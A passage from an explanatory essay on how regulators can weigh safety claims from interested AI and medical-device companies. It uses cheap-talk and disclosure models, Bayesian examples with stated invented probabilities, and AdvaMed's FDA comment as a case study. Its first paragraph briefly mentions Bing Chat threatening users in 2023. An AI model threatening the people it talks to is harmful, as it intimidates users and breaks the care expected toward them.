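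Google warned governments in a paper that the wrong liability rules might "even reduce safety". It wanted changes to general liability law only after thorough research had established that existing laws were failing. Casper and colleagues see a danger in such demands for evidence, because tobacco and fossil fuel companies used similar ones to delay regulation for years. AI companies also control much of the evidence. After Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. Regulators may wait indefinitely for evidence that companies don't have to produce.

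Casper and colleagues accept that limited knowledge can justify postponing a substantive rule. But they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, such as registration, incident reports and outside risk assessments, because these would produce the missing knowledge. They propose 15 such measures and argue that the burden would be fairly light because large developers have already promised to take some of these steps.

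Casper and colleagues mainly target *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by 17 researchers. They complain that five of them did not disclose their ties to companies that regulation might affect. But the article called for strong evidence only before "highly committal" policies, and also called for incident reporting and a registry. The two sides therefore disagree less about what to do than about whether governments should make it compulsory now.

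The comparison with tobacco has limits too. An industry can demand proof in bad faith, but a well-meant rule can also do serious harm, as Peltzman's study illustrates. Process rules also need some evidence, because the reports they require take staff time and officials may never use them. The same standard applies to companies. Google asked for thorough research before any change in the law, but the passage De and colleagues quote contains no evidence that a change would make anyone less safe.

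## How a regulator can weigh evidence from an interested company

A regulator can make the mistake of believing a company's safety argument because the company knows its product better than anyone else. A hospital that accepted Epic's accuracy figures for its sepsis model without checking them made this mistake. A regulator can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss the argument because the company would profit if officials agreed, which is how anyone reasoned who assumed that Waymo must be exaggerating because it sells rides.

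Economists who study informants with a stake in the outcome ask how likely a company would be to make the same claim if the claim were false. Officials learn little from a claim the company would make either way, however expert the company is. If the company could hardly make the claim unless it were true, they can rely on it even when the company has much to gain. How likely a company would be to make a false claim depends largely on whether anyone can check it.

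### When nobody can check the statement

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models the hardest case mathematically. A sender knows something that a receiver doesn't, such as how long a rule would delay a useful product. The sender sends a message that costs nothing and that the receiver can't verify, which economists call cheap talk. The receiver knows what the sender wants, allows for it, and makes a decision that affects them both.

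In this model, a sender whose interests differ from the receiver's can credibly report only which of several ranges the value falls in, not the exact value. The closer their interests are, the more the receiver can learn.

*Cheap Talk* (Wolitzky, 2024), a set of university lecture slides, gives a version of the model that is easy to put numbers to. Suppose the best rule could lie anywhere on a scale from 0 (strictest) to 100 (most lenient), with every point equally likely. Only the company knows where the best rule lies, and it always wants a rule 10 points more lenient. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the actual rule and the one it wants.

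The company can then credibly report only whether the best point is below or above 30. The regulator then chooses the middle of the reported range, which is 15 or 65. If the best point is exactly 30, the company wants 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so it gains nothing by lying. A dividing line at 50 wouldn't work. The regulator would choose 25 or 75, and a company that knew the best point was 45 would want 55. Since 55 is closer to 75 than to 25, the company would falsely claim that the best point was above 50.

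The company could credibly distinguish five ranges if it wanted only 2 points more leniency, but it could convey nothing if it wanted 25 points or more.

Some commenters, such as a trade association that would oppose any new duty, want the same decision whatever the facts are. Wolitzky shows that when the decision is a simple yes or no, the receiver learns nothing from such a sender's messages.

Even an interested company can sometimes make a useful comparison. Wolitzky describes a model by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and doesn't care which one the buyer takes. The buyer can therefore believe the seller about which good is better, and the chance of a sale rises from one half to two thirds. A regulator could ask a company which of two draft provisions would do more harm to patients, instead of asking whether the rule is harmful. But the company has a reason to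 name whichever provision costs it more. Wolitzky suspects that even a slight preference between the two options would undermine the result.

### Why silence can count against a company

Officials can learn much more from a company that can withhold data but not falsify them. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analyses this situation and gives a regulated firm trying to influence a regulator as one example. Milgrom credits the economist Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

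Suppose five companies have each measured the share of tumours that their software finds. The results are 95, 90, 80, 70 and 60 percent. The regulator knows these five numbers but not which company has which. If all five stay silent, it can only assume the average, 79 percent, for each of them. The companies with 95, 90 and 80 percent therefore gain by publishing. The regulator now assumes 65 percent for the two that are still silent, so the company with 70 percent publishes too. The last company gains nothing by publishing, but the regulator can now infer that its result is 60 percent.

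Milgrom also considered a reader who can absorb only part of the data. In that case, the company reports its most favourable results. If it tested its software in 20 hospitals and submits the results from three, the regulator should assume that the other 17 were no better than the worst of those three. The regulator can do this only if it knows that there were 20 tests, so the number of tests can matter as much as the results.

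This reasoning fails in several common situations. Milgrom's main result assumes that the reader can verify a statement such as "I have reported everything I know". A regulator usually can't verify this, and a silent company may have no data. A company with good data may also keep quiet to protect trade secrets or patients' privacy, or because collecting the figures for a comment isn't worth the expense.

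Readers may also be too trusting. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the theory with a simple game in which a sender could disclose a fact to a receiver or withhold it. Senders disclosed favourable facts and withheld unfavourable ones. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about the silence unless they got repeated feedback. Senders' guesses about receivers' reactions were accurate on average, so they had good reason to withhold bad news. Officials may be more experienced than the players, but they rarely get feedback because they seldom find out what a company left out of its comment. An article on VoxEU, an economics site, concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means, and officials who read comments may need the same help.

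### Rival informants

A regulator can also listen to parties who want different things. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts found that competition between informants is not generally enough when the decision-maker is poorly informed. But it can help a decision-maker who lacks knowledge or scepticism if the informants' interests are sufficiently opposed, because then somebody gains by revealing the fact, whatever it is.

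A fact comes out only if someone both has it and gains from disclosing it, and often no one does. Developers of open and closed models attacked each other's approach to safety, but neither side gave the NTIA any figures on its own weak points. In the FDA's docket on monitoring, manufacturers and hospitals disagreed about who should do the monitoring, but both wanted to limit their own paperwork. Patients whose tumours the software missed have the strongest interest in exposing a decline in its accuracy, but they don't have the data.

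Wolitzky describes a more drastic method. If two informants disagree, the decision-maker takes an action that both dislike, which gives both a reason to tell the truth. He warns that the assumptions aren't necessarily realistic. A US agency would also have trouble defending a rule in court if it chose the rule to punish commenters.

### Putting numbers on a claim

Suppose a company tells a regulator that a planned monitoring duty would make patients less safe. Before reading the comment, officials think there is a 30 percent chance that this is true. They estimate that the company would make the claim 95 percent of the time if it were true and 80 percent of the time if it were false. By Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for updating a probability, their belief after reading the comment should be

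(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.80) = 0.285 / 0.845 ≈ 34%.

The comment has barely changed the probability, although the company almost certainly knows more than the officials do. The table applies the same formula to other things the company might do, starting from 30 percent each time. All the probabilities are invented.

| What the company does | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if the claim is false | Officials' belief afterwards |
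|---|---|---|---|
| Asserts the claim | 95% | 80% | 34% |
| Submits audited data that support it | 70% | 10% | 75% |
| Submits no audited data | 30% | 90% | 12.5% |
| Submits supporting data that nobody has audited | 70% | 50% | 37.5% |

Audited data are persuasive because a company with a false claim could rarely produce them. Without an audit, such a company could choose a period or set of hospitals that made its results look good, so its figures would be little more persuasive than its assertion. If the company asserts the claim and also submits audited data, the regulator's belief in the claim rises to about 78 percent, provided the two are independent evidence.

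How much officials should infer from a company's silence depends on the reason for it. Suppose companies fear that rivals will see their data, so they would submit audited data only 20 percent of the time if their claim were true and 5 percent if it were false. If a company then submitted none, officials who had thought its claim 30 percent likely to be true should lower that estimate only to about 27 percent.

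Officials will have to guess these probabilities, and careful people may guess differently. A company's record can help. If the company has predicted harm from every earlier rule, officials have good reason to think it would predict harm from this one whether or not it expected any.

A company's statement is stronger evidence when it goes against the company's own interest. Suppose officials want to know whether manufacturers' existing quality systems miss gradual declines in accuracy, and again start out 30 percent confident that they do. A manufacturer might admit this 20 percent of the time if it were true, but only 1 percent of the time if it were false. An admission would raise the officials' confidence to about 90 percent. Without an admission, their confidence would fall only to about 26 percent, because manufacturers rarely admit such problems even when they exist.

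Olympus made a mild concession of this kind. RAPS reports that it opposed a new framework but called the FDA's focus on real-world monitoring and drift "both timely and essential". This is useful evidence that the problem is real, though Olympus gave up little by saying so, because it also asked to keep the existing rules. Officials should always check whether an apparent concession helps the company in some other way.

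### Why demanding more data can backfire

Data are much better evidence than assertions, but a regulator that demands as much as possible risks being overwhelmed. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) explains how US law encourages commenters to submit too much. The law puts almost no limit on how much material they can submit, and the agency has to consider it. A commenter who leaves out an objection may be unable to raise it in court later, but faces no penalty for submitting a thousand unnecessary pages.

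A well-funded company can therefore gain control of a decision just by wearing out the other participants, without persuading anyone. Groups with little money stop reading, which leaves officials with only one side's technical arguments and threats to sue. This kind of information capture doesn't require corrupt or sympathetic officials. Wagner argues that it can happen even when the company isn't trying to manipulate anyone, because the legal incentives all favour saying more.

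She cites Cary Coglianese's study of EPA rules on hazardous waste, which found that industry commented on 96 percent of them and environmental groups on 44 percent. The gap fits her account, but it doesn't show that the volume of information drove the groups away, since they may have lacked the staff to take part from the beginning. In the AI dockets, Tran and colleagues found no sign that companies cite more sources per page than others do, so the problem may be less severe, at least in the comments themselves.

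Wagner's most direct remedy is to make commenters do more of the sorting. Agencies could limit the length of comments, as appeal courts limit briefs, and require commenters to verify their data and support their main factual claims. One anecdote suggests that page limits remove weak arguments first. A trade association told Coglianese that its comments and the EPA's proposals had filled about a foot and a half of shelf. It had to cut its case to 100 pages for the appeal, and it admitted that it had been "just whining" about some of the issues it dropped.

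A strict limit could also exclude useful test results. An agency could avoid this by limiting only the argument and collecting results separately in a standard format, which would make companies easier to compare.

Two of her other proposals would change who shapes the rule:

- A small team inside the agency would write a first draft with no contact with companies, campaigners or political appointees. This would protect the team from a company's way of framing the problem. It would also cut the team off from most of what companies know, although Wagner would allow requests for specific information.
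- A company with a safer product could ask the agency to restrict a more dangerous rival, and the two would argue about the facts at a hearing. A maker of scan software that stays accurate would then have a reason to expose a competitor whose software doesn't. Wagner accepts that companies would sometimes exaggerate, and relies on the accused company to answer.

### How much proof to require before acting

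The regulator also has to decide how good the evidence must be. In 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14303, "Restoring Gold Standard Science". According to Tran and colleagues, it directs agencies to base their decisions on reproducible and transparent science. The Trump administration also withdrew a 2021 Biden administration memorandum that committed agencies to decisions guided by "the best available science and data".

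It is sensible to ask a company for reproducible evidence, which would exclude a vendor's private accuracy figures until outsiders could repeat the measurement. But the older phrase let officials act on imperfect evidence when nothing better existed, and a strict reading of the new one might not. This matters most for new dangers, where nobody has repeated the studies yet and the regulated companies often hold the data.

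Suppose a rule would prevent 1,000 injuries if a hazard is real, but would cause 100 injuries either way by delaying useful products. On average, the rule prevents more injuries than it causes if the chance that the hazard is real exceeds 10 percent. At 40 percent, it prevents an expected 400 injuries and causes 100, but an official who insisted on being 95 percent sure that the hazard is real would reject it.

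A high standard of proof favours whatever the law already is, so it doesn't always favour less regulation. HTI-5, for example, proposes to withdraw disclosure requirements for clinical software, and a high standard would require good evidence that hospitals can do without the disclosures. The standard becomes one-sided if officials demand reproducible studies before adopting a protective rule but accept an unsupported claim that the rule would be dangerous.

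### Tools for checking a comment

Asking better questions takes fewer resources than a regulator's other tools. Officials can ask how many tests a company ran, how many found a fault, and how long the repair took. They mainly need enough expertise to choose the questions. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, partly to reduce dependence on industry.

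The monitoring docket is only slightly encouraging. The FDA asked detailed questions, such as what triggers a closer evaluation and how companies balance human review with automated monitoring, but the associations' main public answer was still a general defence of the existing rules. However, the FDA had asked mostly about methods. It did not ask how often a device's accuracy had fallen or how long the manufacturer took to notice.

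Funding disclosures reveal interests that a reader couldn't otherwise see, such as a company's payment for a university study. A short standard form would take commenters little effort. However, the form wouldn't show whether a study was right, and it could lead officials to dismiss good research because of who paid for it. No case in these dockets shows that a disclosure changed a decision.

If officials or approved researchers can examine a company's data without publishing them, a company with good results has less reason to withhold them, and officials can infer more from a refusal. But nobody else can challenge the figures. Companies also tend to claim confidentiality broadly when they can, as the redacted crash reports for driverless cars show. An agency could reduce these problems by publishing summary figures, such as the number of faults per thousand devices, while keeping the underlying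 files confidential.

Independent replication has the best record in these cases, because outside researchers used it to correct Epic's accuracy figures and to confirm Waymo's safety claim. But it is slow and needs records that companies or hospitals may refuse to share.

Penalties for false statements make lying riskier. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes talk that nobody can check and data that nobody can falsify as the two ends of a continuum, and a credible threat of prosecution moves a comment towards the second, more reliable end. Prosecutors punished Cruise for its false crash report, for example. But the threat works only for statements of fact. It is almost impossible to prosecute a company for predicting that a rule may harm patients, or for leaving something out of a comment that has no required contents.

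An agency could partly fix the second problem by having a senior manager at the company sign a statement that the comment includes all the company's relevant tests. This is the closest practical substitute for Milgrom's assumption that readers can detect withheld data. The company's lawyers might then advise it to submit nothing, so the statement would work best with reports the law already requires.

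Public money could pay for someone to read and answer technical submissions. Wagner suggests subsidies for public-interest groups, prizes for the most useful comments, and government advocates for people who would otherwise have no voice. A 1996 US law set a precedent by giving small businesses an ombudsman and advocates in the regulatory process. Wagner would tie subsidies to obscure, technical rules, because campaign groups already take part in the prominent ones. Someone would have to choose the recipients, and a group that depends on an agency's money may hesitate to criticise it. Wagner's ideas are only proposals, and Wagner concedes that an advocate's effectiveness would be hard to measure.

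When a prediction can't be checked in advance by any of these means, a regulator can adopt the rule for a limited time, or for only some products, and decide beforehand what to count. The crash-reporting order for driverless cars shows the value of collecting data over several years, though NHTSA didn't design it as a trial and never required the mileage figures needed for a fair comparison. A trial also leaves some people with the worse arrangement until it ends, and companies may behave unusually well while officials are watching. An agency may be reluctant to end a rule it has already defended, but a fixed end date helps because the agency then has to justify keeping the rule.

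### AdvaMed's sentence

AdvaMed told the FDA that "duplicative or prescriptive new requirements for performance monitoring" risked undermining patient safety and innovation, as MedTech Dive reports. A duplicative requirement wastes effort almost by definition. The FDA needed to know whether a particular requirement would be duplicative, and whether the wasted effort would harm patients.

AdvaMed would very probably have written the sentence even if it were false, given its members' costs and its earlier defence of the existing rules. The sentence should therefore change officials' minds about as little as the bare assertion in the table. They shouldn't dismiss it either, because AdvaMed's members know what their engineers do all day and the FDA doesn't. The FDA could use that knowledge by asking each manufacturer:

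1. Which existing duty already requires you to compare your device's output with patients' later diagnoses?
2. How many AI devices do you sell, and for how many have you made this comparison in the past two years?
3. In how many did accuracy fall, who noticed, and how long did it take?
4. How many hours do your staff spend investigating faults, and how many investigations are waiting?
5. Would a prescribed test method or a duty to report results from your own method take more of those hours?

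It matters that the questions go to manufacturers as well as to AdvaMed. A company with an excellent monitoring programme gains by showing its figures, and its disclosure makes other companies' silence more suspicious. A trade association has to represent its weakest members as well as its best, so it has good reason to speak in general terms, and officials can't tell from its silence which companies have something to hide.

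A manufacturer might answer that it has no such data. That is usually an innocent reason for silence, but here it would weaken the argument, because a company that has never compared its device's output with later diagnoses can't know that its existing quality system catches a gradual decline.

The FDA could also improve the reports manufacturers must already file. The American Hospital Association suggested adding fields for the stability of an algorithm and for differences between the patients in its training data and the patients it is now used on. This would cost much less than a separate monitoring system. But manufacturers file these reports after a malfunction, an injury or a death, so the new fields would help only when someone had noticed a problem.

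The FDA could test whether extra monitoring draws staff away from repairs by running a one-year trial with companies that sell similar scan software. It would randomly assign half of them to compare their software's output with later diagnoses every month, while the others carried on as before. For both groups, officials would record how many faults were found, how long repairs took and how many investigations were still open. Even complete answers would not show this effect, because it is a prediction, and ECRI's project in hospitals won't show it either, because it places no new work on manufacturers.

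The FDA might need volunteers, because it may lack the authority to impose such a duty on devices it has already authorised. Volunteers would probably have better quality systems than average, but the results would still bear directly on AdvaMed's claim. If the monitored companies found more faults and repaired them just as quickly, the warning would be wrong for this kind of monitoring. If they found nothing new and their repairs slowed down, AdvaMed would be right, and the FDA would know how much harm the requirement might do.
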